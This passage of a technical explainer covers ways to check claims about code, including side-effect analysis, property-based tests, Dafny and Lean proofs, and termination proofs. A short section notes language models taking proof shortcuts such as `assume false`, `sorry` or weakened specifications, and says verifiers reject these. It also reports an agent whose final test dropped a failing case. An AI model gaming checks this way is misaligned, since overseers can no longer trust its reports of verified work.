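The claim is now about a single run, and an SMT solver can refute it with `x = 1`, `rate1 = 1` and `rate2 = 2`. For `chunk`, which has no hidden inputs, both copies compute equal values at every step, so the assertion holds. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any claim that k runs can refute becomes an ordinary safety claim about k copies of the program running side by side.

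### Following an effect through the calls

A static purity analysis examines the code and can cover all inputs at once. Saarland University's *What is side-effect analysis?* describes such analyses as usually conservative, meaning they don't classify a method as pure if it might have a side effect. As with exceptions, no analysis can be exact for every program.

Sălcianu and Rinard's analysis works on one method at a time, starting with those that call no others. For each method it builds a graph of the objects involved, which separates objects that the method creates from objects that it received or read from elsewhere. It records every write to an object and then ignores the writes to new ones. To see how an effect travels, add one more function to the variant of `chunk`:

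```python
def safe_chunks(items, size):
    return take_chunks(list(items), size)
```

1. `take` appends to `piece`, which is new, so the analysis ignores that. It also removes an item from `items`, so the result is "`take` changes its first argument".
2. `take_chunks` passes its own `items` to `take`, so it changes its first argument too.
3. `safe_chunks` passes `list(items)`, a new list. The change affects an object that didn't exist before the call, so `safe_chunks` is pure.

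A search for the text `items.pop` would miss the change if a programmer wrote `rest = items` and then `rest.pop(0)`. Two names for the same object are aliases, and the graph records that both lead to it. Sălcianu and Rinard mention an older tool, ChAsE, that collects writes without tracking aliases and is therefore unsound.

The analysis is also informative about impure methods. In one example, a method swaps the two coordinates of every point in a linked list, and the analysis finds that it can change only locations of the form `list.head.next*.data.(x|y)`, where the star stands for any number of steps along the list. So the method may change the points' coordinates but not the list's length or order, which is a claim that an explanation of the code might well make.

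Huang and colleagues use a type system instead. Their tool, ReImInfer, labels each reference to an object as "readonly", "mutable" or "polyread". A "polyread" reference is one that the method itself doesn't use to change anything, but that some of its callers may. For example, one caller may change the date that `getDate` returns while another only reads it. A method is pure if none of its parameters is "mutable" and it changes nothing through a static field, Java's counterpart of a global variable. In one of their examples, a method `m2` prints a number through the static field `System.out`, which changes the output stream, so `m2` is impure. Another method, `m3`, only calls `m2`, so it is impure too.

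### Where the analysis has to assume the worst

An effect can only travel along a call chain if the analysis knows which code each call runs. Several common features hide this:

- **Dynamic dispatch.** The method that a call runs can depend on the class of the object. Sălcianu and Rinard combine the effects of all candidates, so they need to know every class in the program. ReImInfer treats a method as impure if any method that overrides it is impure.
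- **Reflection.** A program can choose a method by name while it runs, as in `getattr(items, name)()`. If the name comes from a file, the call could run any method of the object.
- **Native code.** Java programs can call compiled code in other languages. Sălcianu and Rinard assume that such code may change any object it can reach, except for several common methods whose effects they described by hand.

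A checker that doesn't assume the worst about unknown code can wrongly confirm that a method is pure. For a fair comparison with Sălcianu and Rinard's tool, Huang and colleagues had ReImInfer assume that library methods outside two standard packages don't change static fields. The older tool assumed this for all unknown library methods, so it classified a method called `median` as pure even though it creates a random-number generator, which in Java changes a hidden static field. ReImInfer detected the change because it had analyzed the relevant library package.

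Purity is harder to check in Python because even `len(items)` is a dynamic call, and a subclass of `list` can define its own `__len__` that writes to a file. The claim that `chunk` has no side effects is true for ordinary lists, but the annotation `list[int]` also allows subclasses. *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) lists dynamic dispatch, functions passed as values, code that modifies code, frequent exceptions and customizable attribute lookup as obstacles to precise analysis of Python. Its framework had the best overall recall of nine tools in taint analysis on a synthetic benchmark. Taint analysis tracks whether untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation, so the result is not evidence of how well such a tool would recognize pure functions.

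### Effects in the type

Some languages require a function's type to include its effects, whether the programmer or the compiler supplies them. In Haskell, a function that reads a line of text and returns it has the result type `IO String`, while a function with the result type `String` can't read input unless it uses one of a few unsafe features. `IO` is a monad, a type that wraps computations and provides a way to chain them. An effect system does something similar by adding a list of possible effects to each function's type.

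Tracking effects in types is burdensome because effects spread to callers. If a function deep in a program starts to print, every function that calls it, directly or not, needs a new type. Functions that take other functions as arguments are especially awkward, because their effects depend on the argument. According to *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025), this has been a major obstacle to effect systems in Scala.

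An alternative is capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. A capability is an object that gives access to an effect, such as `console` for printing, and the compiler tracks which capabilities a function can hold. A function that prints a greeting has the type `String ->{console} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> String` holds no capabilities, so it can't print. If `logger` is created from a file and the console, a function whose only capability is `logger` can affect only that file and the console. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a way to exclude whole kinds of capability, which would suit claims such as "it never uses the network".

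The listed capabilities are an upper bound on a function's effects. A function that returns `f` without calling it still counts as holding `f`, so a listed capability doesn't show that the effect ever happens.

Measurements exist for all three approaches, though on different code and different computers:

| Method | Code | Time | Annotations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sălcianu and Rinard | ten small Java programs | 3.4 to 7.2 s each | none | 31 to 89% of each program's own methods pure |
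| Huang and colleagues | 13 Java programs and libraries, up to 348,229 lines | 3.2 to 81.1 s each | none | 31 to 69% of methods pure |
| Xu, Bračevac and colleagues | much of Scala's standard library, 52,160 lines | 3.9 s of a 29.2 s compilation | about 3% of lines changed | 88% of methods kept their signatures |

The shares of pure methods don't measure precision, because nobody knows how many methods are pure. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring it by comparing their results with those of Sălcianu and Rinard's tool on 326 methods. The tools disagreed on 59, and Huang and colleagues attributed 51 of the disagreements to limitations or bugs in the older tool and four to those in their own. They were judging their own work, but they described each group of differences. The Scala figures also depend partly on trusting the programmer, because the library contains 30 places where an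 unsafe cast or a similar step overrides the checker.

A language model that writes code can also write the types. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write Scala programs that use tools, then compiled the programs with capture checking. Confidential data comes in a wrapper that accepts only functions without capabilities, so a program that tries to write a secret to a file doesn't compile. The compiler also rejects reflection and unchecked casts, which could hide a capability. The models' task performance did not drop significantly. Programs can still throw exceptions, which the system turns into ordinary failure values at run time.

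The fact that code is written in a functional language is weaker evidence that it is pure. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that models writing in functional languages often produce imperative code, written as a sequence of commands that change state, and that this became more common as their programs became more correct. An explanation that calls such code pure because of its language therefore needs the same checks as any other.

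### Caches, logs and lazy initialization

Some side effects don't matter to most callers. For example, a function may cache its results so that it can return them faster next time. A snapshot of memory shows the change, but the caller gets the same results as without the cache. Many programmers call such a function "observationally pure".

Sălcianu and Rinard set their analysis to treat Java's standard methods for comparing objects and computing hash codes as pure, but some of these methods cache their results. They checked by hand that such methods changed only cache fields, then ignored those changes, and acknowledged that this gave up soundness. Odersky and colleagues likewise let programmers mark a module with a hidden cache as safe, which leaves the proof to the programmer.

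The exception is easy to grant by mistake. Here is `chunk` with a cache:

```python
cache = {}

def cached_chunk(items, size):
    key = (tuple(items), size)
    if key not in cache:
        cache[key] = chunk(items, size)
    return cache[key]
```

The first call `cached_chunk([1, 2], 1)` returns `[[1], [2]]`. If the caller then appends `[3]` to this result, the list in the cache changes too, and the next identical call returns `[[1], [2], [3]]`. Calling the function twice in a row would not reveal the problem, which appears only if something changes the result between calls. Returning a deep copy or an immutable type would fix it.

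With lazy initialization, a function prepares something on its first call, such as settings loaded from a file, and reuses it afterwards. A test that makes a warm-up call before it starts recording will miss the file read and wrongly support the claim that the function never reads files. Each recorded run should therefore start in a fresh process.

Logging doesn't affect the result either, but by Huang and colleagues' rule a single print statement makes a function and all its callers impure. In a program that logs everywhere, hardly any function would count as pure. Someone who wants to know whether two calls can safely run in a different order can reasonably ignore logging, as long as the verdict records that it was ignored. But if the function receives a password, the most important thing to check may be whether it writes its arguments to a log.

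## Every input, without a bound

A function without side effects can still return the wrong list. For `chunk`, the main claim to check is that for every list and every `size` of at least 1, joining the pieces gives back the original list. Tests can try only some of these infinitely many inputs, while a proof can cover them all.

### What a thousand passes show

A single failing test refutes the claim, but no number of passing tests can prove it. If the test inputs are drawn at random, though, passing tests do limit how often the function can fail.

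Suppose the function gives a wrong result with probability $p$ on each random input. As with flaky tests, $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. To bound $p$, find the largest value for which this would still happen at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A higher rate is still possible, but it would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million passes, and no number of passes lowers it to zero.

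The bound on the failure rate holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a version of `chunk` drops everything after the 10,000th item, and the tests draw lists of up to 50 items. The failure rate on such lists is zero, so the bound is correct. But the function fails on every call in a program that works with lists of a million items.

The bound also doesn't apply to examples a programmer picked by hand, because they aren't random draws. Hand-picked examples can still be better at finding errors, since a programmer will think of the empty list, which a random generator may rarely produce.

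### Full coverage of a wrong function

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests, where a branch is one of the ways a condition can turn out. High coverage sounds like a way around the sampling problem, but this variant of `chunk` shows why it isn't:

```python
def chunk_by_two(items, size):
    out = []
    i = 0
    while len(items) > i:
        out.append(items[i:i+size])
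        i += 2
    return out
```

The call `chunk_by_two([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` returns the right pieces. It runs every line and makes the loop condition both true and false, so this one test reaches 100% line and branch coverage. With a `size` of 3, the function returns `[[1, 2, 3], [3, 4, 5], [5]]`, which repeats two items.

Low coverage tells us more than high coverage does. If a line never ran, the tests can't have found an error in it.

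A better measure of a test is how many mutants it detects. A mutant is a copy of the program with a small deliberate error, such as the 2 in `chunk_by_two`. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, even after controlling for coverage.

### Property-based tests

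A property-based test checks a general statement on many generated inputs. Here is one for the claim about `chunk`, written with the Python library Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(min_value=1))
def test_join(items, size):
    assert sum(chunk(items, size), []) == items
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the generator, which draws a list of integers and a `size` of at least 1. The last line is the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a result is acceptable. In general, the claim has the form

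$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad \mathit{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

where $\mathit{pre}$ says which inputs are valid and $P$ is the property. The test approximates "for all" by sampling.

If the oracle rejects a result, Hypothesis shrinks the input by looking for a smaller one that still fails. For `chunk_by_two`, a smallest failing input is the list `[0, 0]` with a `size` of 1. The function returns `[[0]]`, which loses an item. The error is much easier to find from this input than from a list of forty random numbers.

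Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If these were independent draws, passing all of them would only bound the failure rate at about 3%, so a fast function like `chunk` is worth testing on more inputs.

The property can also be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops half the elements would pass this test.

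### Property-based tests by language models

Practitioners consider finding good properties the hardest part of the method, and language models can now do much of this work. Naziri and colleagues tried two such tools on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler GCC and the deep-learning library PyTorch. The better tool, Agentic-PBT, uses an agent that reads the documentation and code, writes tests, runs them, and revises any test whose failure looks like a false alarm.

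Naziri and colleagues sorted 500 of its tests by the main thing they check. The examples in the last column are for `chunk`:

| Kind of oracle | Share of tests | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract | 54% | checks one result against a condition | no piece has more than `size` items |
| metamorphic | 21% | compares two related calls | adding an item at the end changes no piece before the last |
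| differential | 19% | compares two implementations | another function for splitting lists gives the same pieces |
| algebraic | 3.5% | undoes the operation | joining the pieces gives back the list |
| implicit | 1.5% | checks only for crashes | the call doesn't crash |

The property was stated in the documentation for 78% of the tests and in the code for 14%. A language model labelled the tests. In a sample of 100, a second model agreed with it on the kind of oracle for 82% of tests and on the source of the property for 75%, so the figures for sources are less certain than those for kinds of oracle.

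One test checked cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday, so a job with this setting shouldn't run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared the model's predictions with the times cronie lists. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on the Monday. Somebody who explained the setting by paraphrasing the manual would have repeated its false claim.

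Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs to the programs' maintainers. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which leaves 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The others were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a way to check whether a result is right.

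These reports had passed several rounds of filtering. Two researchers examined a random sample of 30 unfiltered failures and judged only nine to be real defects. For the simpler tool, which doesn't run its own tests, the figure was four out of 30. In the other cases the test was wrong, often because it required something that the documentation leaves open. A failing test therefore refutes the property as written in the test, and somebody still has to check whether that property matches the claim in the explanation.

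Property-based tests can also pass when the code is wrong. In one session, an agent found and reported that a PyTorch function fails when it has no dimensions to rearrange, but the agent's final test no longer generates such calls, so anyone who runs only that test will miss the failure. Shukla and colleagues measured how often property-based tests miss errors by running two agents on Python libraries with 365 planted bugs. The agents found 88% and 85% of the bugs, and 23 were missed by both.

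Their main experiment compared two sources of properties. One agent derived properties from the requirements of 25 applications before looking at the code, and the other derived them from the code alone. A language model then judged the failing tests and identified 169 likely bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, the first alone found 56, and the second alone found 43. If a program consistently applies a wrong rule, every test derived from its code will pass, so a test of an explanation should take its property from the explanation.

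Writing the tests costs little. With Claude Opus 5, Agentic-PBT spent $671 on 2,352 tests of 300 features, or about $2.20 per feature. With the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash, each test cost less than a cent, but the tests covered less of the programs. For the databases, compilers and system software, the researchers also spent about 30 minutes per kind of program writing, with a model's help, the code that starts the program and returns its output.

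### A proof with a loop invariant

A proof can cover every list at once. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass. For `chunk`, the invariant is that the joined pieces in `out` equal `items[:i]`, the first `i` items. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, `out` is empty and `i` is 0. Joining no pieces gives an empty list, and `items[:0]` is also empty.
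2. Suppose the invariant holds before a pass. The pass appends `items[i:i+size]`, so the joined pieces become `items[:i]` followed by `items[i:i+size]`, which is `items[:i+size]`. Then `i` grows by `size`, and the invariant holds again.
3. At the exit, `i` is at least the length of the list, so `items[:i]` is the whole list. By the invariant, the joined pieces equal `items`.

The second step works for any pass through the loop, so three short arguments cover lists of every length. They show that the result is right whenever the loop ends, but proving that it ends requires a separate argument.

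Finding the invariant is the hard part. Here we can get it by replacing `items` in the claim with the part of `items` that the loop has processed so far. This works for many simple loops, but when loops are nested, each one usually needs its own invariant, and programs that change data in place also need statements about what stays the same.

### What a verifier does with it

Dafny can check the three steps automatically if the programmer supplies the invariant:

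```dafny
function Join(pieces: seq<seq<int>>): seq<int> {
  if |pieces| == 0 then []
  else Join(pieces[..|pieces|-1]) + pieces[|pieces|-1]
}

method Chunk(items: seq<int>, size: int)
  returns (out: seq<seq<int>>)
  requires size >= 1
  ensures Join(out) == items
{
  out := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |items|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |items|
    invariant Join(out) == items[..i]
  {
    var next := if i + size < |items| then i + size else |items|;
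    var piece := items[i..next];
    assert (out + [piece])[..|out|] == out;
    assert items[..i] + piece == items[..next];
    out := out + [piece];
    i := next;
  }
  assert items[..i] == items;
}
```

`requires` gives the conditions the inputs must satisfy, and `ensures` gives those for the result. Two vertical bars around a list give its length. The `assert` lines are hints for the solver, and Dafny proves each one before using it. The code needs the variable `next` because a slice in Dafny cannot extend past the end of a list.

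Dafny turns the method into formulas. For the second step of the proof, with $n$ for the length of the list, $s$ for `size` and $J$ for the joined pieces, the main formula is

$$0 \le i < n,\;\; s \ge 1,\;\; J = \text{items}[..i] \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; J + \text{items}[i..m] = \text{items}[..m], \quad m = \min(i+s,\, n).$$

An SMT solver then looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If it shows that there are none, this step is done. Bounded model checking also gives a solver the negation of a claim, but it needs a copy of the loop body for every pass, while a proof with an invariant needs only one.

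When a solver checks a loop using invariants, it can use only what the invariants state about earlier passes. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to `n`. One invariant is that the sum so far equals `i * (i + 1) / 2`, and another is that `i` lies between 0 and `n`. Without the second, the solver can establish only that `i` is at least `n` when the loop ends, not that they are equal, so it can't prove the result even though the program is correct.

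### Why a failed proof refutes nothing

The Python version of `chunk` has a similar problem if the invariant doesn't require `i` to be at least 0. A solver can then set `items` to `[a, b]`, `size` to 1 and `i` to −1. In Python, `items[:-1]` means everything except the last item, so the invariant holds if the joined pieces are `[a]`. The next pass appends `items[-1:0]`, which is empty, and sets `i` to 0. The joined pieces are still `[a]`, but `items[:0]` is empty, so the invariant no longer holds.

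No run reaches the state the solver found, because `i` starts at 0 and only grows. The state therefore reveals a gap in the proof rather than a real counterexample. Adding "`i` is at least 0" to the invariant closes the gap.

A proof can fail because the claim is false, because an invariant is missing or too weak, or because the solver runs out of time. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) notes that the complete program has to verify under Dafny's normal settings, not just each part on its own. The paper's workflow therefore measures which parts take the solver the most effort and restructures their proofs.

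A failed proof attempt should count as "undecided", because refuting the claim requires a real input that violates it or a proof of the opposite. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that tries to prove either a statement or its negation. Of 600 statements from industrial verification, it proved 588 and refuted nine.

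### What proofs cost

The best-known example of how much human work such proofs take is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers published its correctness proof in 2009. The proof has around 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the kernel's own proof and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could use.

Language models have changed this a great deal. In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and had each write both a program and its proof, normally with five attempts. The languages were Dafny, Lean and Verus, which adds proofs to Rust:

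| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. Dafny's numbers have no size limit, while a Verus proof has to show that the program's fixed-width numbers never overflow. The models had probably seen Lean mostly in mathematics. The tasks also differed somewhat between the languages.

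Checking an explanation requires proving something about code that already exists. DafnyBench comes closer to this task. It consists of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed, and the model has to supply enough of these for Dafny to accept each program again. The best result was 68% in 2024 and 89% for a single model in 2025. Breen and colleagues' system reached 92.7% in 2026, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 20 attempts per program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or build a proof that depends on the rest of a repository.

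*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a Verus benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects. The best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of them. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

The fastest progress has been in Lean. On VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programs, the best result its makers reported in 2025 was proofs for 4.9% of the tasks, with one attempt at each. Later that year, the company Harmonic reported 160 proofs and 23 refutations. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver settled all 189 by proof or refutation, using Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. They didn't test the model without EasyProver, so it is unclear how much EasyProver contributed.

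For a harder test, a model wrote Rust programs for LeetCode problems, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the programs. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of the 2,000 statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, and left almost all the others undecided.

The proofs are long, with a median file of 104 lines and a maximum of 1,167, for a 55-line Rust program. One 67-line program sorts the numbers at even positions in increasing order and those at odd positions in decreasing order. The proof shows only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, but its file has 336 lines because every read from a list needs a proof that the position exists. EasyProver couldn't even prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error.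 The hardest successful proofs took more than 300 agents in a single run.

A model that writes its own program can choose a slow algorithm because it is easy to prove correct, whereas someone checking an explanation has to work with whatever algorithm the code uses. Success rates for such models should therefore be treated with some caution. Breen and colleagues had models write and verify solutions to 250 contest problems, and the verification succeeded for 56.4%. When they ran the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems on the original contest tests, none gave a wrong answer, but 89 exceeded the time or memory limit.

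### "This rewrite behaves the same"

Explanations of a code change often contain a claim about two programs. Suppose somebody replaces `chunk` with this shorter version and writes that it behaves the same:

```python
def short_chunk(items, size):
    return [items[i:i+size] for i in range(0, len(items), size)]
```

This claim covers every input, and it is false for an empty list with a `size` of 0. `chunk` returns an empty list, while `short_chunk` raises a `ValueError` because `range` doesn't accept a step of 0. For a non-empty list and a negative `size`, `chunk` never returns, while `short_chunk` returns an empty list. The rewrite behaves the same as the original for every `size` of at least 1, which may be all its author meant.

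A claim that a new function matches an old one on every input is unusually easy to test, because the old function supplies the expected results and nobody has to write a specification. A property-based test can call both functions on the same random inputs and compare the results. The 3/n bound applies here too, so even thousands of matches don't prove that the functions agree on every input.

Passing an existing set of tests is much weaker evidence. In the SWE-bench benchmark, agents repair real bugs, and the project's tests decide whether a repair counts as successful. Shukla and colleagues cite a study in which almost a third of the passing repairs behaved differently from the developers' own. Some of those differences may be harmless, but any of them would refute a claim of identical behavior.

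A proof needs an invariant that connects the two programs. For `chunk` and `short_chunk`, the invariant is that after the same number k of passes, both have built the same pieces and `i` equals k times `size`. This is easy because the loops take the same steps. If the rewrite uses a different algorithm, there may be no such simple correspondence, and it is often better to prove that both programs meet the same full specification. Comparing two runs can take a lot of work even when both are runs of the same program. The 1,167-line proof that a change to a function's input leaves its result the same has to follow two runs through six parts of the translated loops.

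### A narrow language

Verification can be easier in a language with a limited purpose. Ansible is a language for setting up computers, with programs that are lists of tasks such as "install this package" or "copy this file". Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a verifier for it, Astrogator, which works in four steps:

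1. Somebody states the goal in a formal language that reads almost like English, so that a user without programming knowledge can confirm it.
2. The tool translates this query into changes to a simplified model of a computer, with files, users and packages. A hand-written knowledge base supplies details, such as the name of a package on each operating system.
3. It translates the Ansible program into changes to the same model, using a hand-written description of each kind of task.
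4. It runs the program symbolically, with unknowns in place of facts about the computer, and checks whether the program achieves the goal.

Most of these Ansible programs need no loop invariant. The reference solutions to the 21 test problems had at most four tasks each, and a task can repeat only over the items of a list. The difficult part is describing what each task does to the computer, which experts have to do only once for each kind of task.

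The unknowns matter because an Ansible program can work on one computer and fail on another. One task was to set an environment variable by replacing a line in a file. Some generated programs searched for lines that begin with the variable's name, but didn't include the equals sign that follows it. For a variable named `key`, such a program would also replace the line for `keys`. A test on a computer without a variable like `keys` would not detect this error.

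Six language models, all now old, wrote 1,260 programs for the problems. Councilman and colleagues judged the programs almost entirely by running them on virtual machines:

| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 programs judged correct | 277 | 57 |
| 926 programs judged incorrect | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the 57 correct programs it rejected, 39 used a valid alternative that its model of the computer or its knowledge base didn't cover. For example, it required the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. The other 18 used features it didn't support, such as shell commands.

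According to Councilman and colleagues, 61 of the 70 accepted programs do achieve the goal under extra assumptions that weren't true on the test machines. For a user whose computer meets those assumptions, the tests rejected correct programs. Without these 61, Astrogator accepted nine of 865 incorrect programs, or about 1%. Seven of the nine could do something undesirable that the query didn't mention.

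People wrote all the queries in this experiment, so the results don't include errors in translating the user's English.

### What a proof trusts

How far a proof can be trusted depends on the tool that checks it. Dafny relies on its own translation into formulas and on a large solver, so an error in either could lead it to accept a false claim. Lean checks every finished proof with a small program called a kernel, which is easier to inspect. Anyone with the same version of Lean can repeat the check.

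Language models add another risk, because they sometimes take shortcuts that the tool allows. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, and Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, with a warning. Breen and colleagues reject programs that contain such constructs or weaken the original specification. EasyProver can't edit the statement it has to prove, and a separate program checks that the final proof contains no placeholder and uses only approved axioms. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) also mentions checks for specifications that promise nothing or are trivially true.

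A proof also relies on a description of the programming language. The Dafny version of `chunk` is a translation of the Python function that differs slightly from it. For a list of five items and a `size` of 2, `i` ends at 5 in Dafny and at 6 in Python. The proof applies to the Python function only if the translation preserves the behavior that matters, and that condition is again a claim that two programs behave the same.

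Ganguly and colleagues tested this claim for their translations by running each Rust program and its Lean version on the same inputs, and they kept only pairs whose outputs all matched. This is good evidence but not a proof. Number sizes are a common source of differences. In a C version of `chunk` with 32-bit numbers, `i + size` can overflow if the list has more than about a billion items, and a proof about Dafny's unlimited integers doesn't cover that case.

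Finally, a proof relies on the specification, which may not match the English sentence. The specification for `chunk`, for example, is too weak. A function that returns `[items]` satisfies it for every list and every `size`, because joining a single piece gives back that piece. Checking the claim that the pieces have the given size requires a second `ensures` line about their lengths, and another loop invariant to prove it.

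## Termination, liveness and running time

The loop invariant for `chunk` doesn't show that the loop ends. Running the code can't settle whether it always finishes, because an unfinished run may still end. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (Fathi, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) also points out that no finite number of finished runs implies that all runs finish.

### Safety and liveness

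Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions in 1985. They treat a run as a sequence of program states and a property as the set of runs it allows.

- A safety property is one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
- A liveness property is one where every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

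"`chunk` never raises an exception" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo an exception. "`chunk` finishes" is a liveness property, because a run that hasn't finished yet might still finish later.

The continuation may be one that the program can't produce. After `chunk([1], 0)` has looped a million times, one can still imagine `i` jumping to 1 and the loop ending, although the code never does this. So nobody can refute termination just by watching a run, but they can by proving from the code that the loop never ends.

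Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, total correctness consists of partial correctness (safety) and termination (liveness).

Many programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run forever. A typical liveness claim about a server is "every request is eventually answered". An hour's wait does not refute this claim, because the answer may still come. But "the server answers every request within five seconds" is a safety claim, and one slow answer refutes it. It is therefore worth asking whether an author who writes "eventually" can give a time limit.

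Liveness claims about programs with several tasks usually need a fairness assumption. Suppose a scheduler decides which of a server's two clients to serve next. If it always picks the first client, the second never gets an answer, even if the code for handling requests is correct. Weak fairness rules this out by requiring that a task that stays ready to run eventually runs. Strong fairness requires that a task that becomes ready again and again also runs again and again. The difference matters when a task waits for a lock that other tasks keep taking and releasing. The waiting task is ready only while the lock is free, so weak fairness allows it to wait forever.

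Fairness is itself a liveness claim about the environment, so no test can refute it. Anyone who reports a verdict that relies on fairness should list it as an assumption.

### Proving that `chunk` finishes

A proof of termination normally uses a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of the program. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, require two things of a ranking function $f$. For every pass of the loop that takes the program from state $s$ to state $s'$,

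$$f(s) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(s) > f(s').$$

For `chunk` with a `size` of at least 1, `len(items) - i` works. A pass starts only if `len(items)` is greater than `i`, so the value is then at least 1. Each pass adds `size` to `i`, which lowers the value by at least 1. The value must eventually drop below 1, so the loop ends. For five items and a `size` of 2, the values are 5, 3, 1 and, after the last pass, −1.

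Dafny found this argument by itself when it checked the `Chunk` method. For a loop that runs while `i < |items|`, it tries `|items| - i` as the ranking function unless the programmer supplies another.

The values must come from a set in which they can't keep decreasing forever. Whole numbers from 0 upward qualify, but fractions don't, because 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never reach 0. The loop `while x > 0: x = x / 2` never ends if `x` starts as a positive number and is stored as an exact fraction. With Python's ordinary floating-point numbers and a starting value of 1.0, it ends after 1,075 passes, when the result is too small to store and becomes 0.

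Once somebody has proposed a ranking function, checking it is a safety problem. The two conditions can go into the code as an assertion:

```python
while len(items) > i:
    old = len(items) - i
    out.append(items[i:i+size])
    i += size
    assert old >= 0 and old > len(items) - i
```

If a verifier proves that this assertion never fails for a `size` of at least 1, the loop always ends. If the assertion fails, the proposed ranking function is wrong, but another one may still work.

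### Proving that a loop never ends

For a `size` of 0 and a non-empty list, `chunk` starts with `i` at 0, and every pass adds 0. The loop condition is true whenever `i` is 0, so the program never leaves the set of states with `i = 0`. Such a set is a recurrent set. It proves that a loop can run forever if three things hold:

1. Some run of the program reaches the set.
2. The loop condition is true in every state of the set.
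3. From every state in the set, a pass can lead back into the set.

The simpler method of running the program and looking for a repeated state fails here, because each pass appends another empty piece to `out`, so the complete state never repeats. With a negative `size`, even `i` takes a new value on every pass, but it stays at or below 0, so the states with `i <= 0` form a recurrent set.

Together, the two proofs show that, with unlimited memory, `chunk` runs forever exactly when `size` is 0 or less and the list isn't empty.

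### How tools search for these proofs

A common way to find a ranking function is to start from a template. With $n$ for the length of the list and $s$ for `size`, a tool might try

$$f = a\,n + b\,i + c\,s + d$$

and ask a solver for numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that meet both conditions whenever $n > i$ and $s \ge 1$. A pass lowers $f$ by $-b\,s$, so $b$ has to be negative. The choice $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 0$ works and gives `len(items) - i`.

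Some loops have no ranking function of this form. Li and colleagues give the following example:

```python
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If `x` starts at 3 and `y` at −2, `x` rises to 5 and 6, stays at 6 for a pass, and then falls to 5, 3 and 0. With the template $f = ax + by + c$, each pass lowers $f$ by $ay - b$. If $a$ isn't 0, some value of $y$ makes that amount zero or negative, so $f$ doesn't fall. If $a$ is 0, $b$ has to be negative for $f$ to fall, but then $f$ itself becomes negative once $y$ is large enough, possibly while `x` is still positive. Therefore no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ works.

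The argument needs two phases. While `y` is 0 or less, `-y` falls on every pass, and once `y` is positive, `x` falls. The pair `(-y, x)` is a multiphase ranking function, in which each component takes over when the one before it has become negative. Tools also look for lexicographic ranking functions, in which a later component may rise as long as an earlier one falls, just as the day in a date counting down may jump from 1 to 31 when the month falls.

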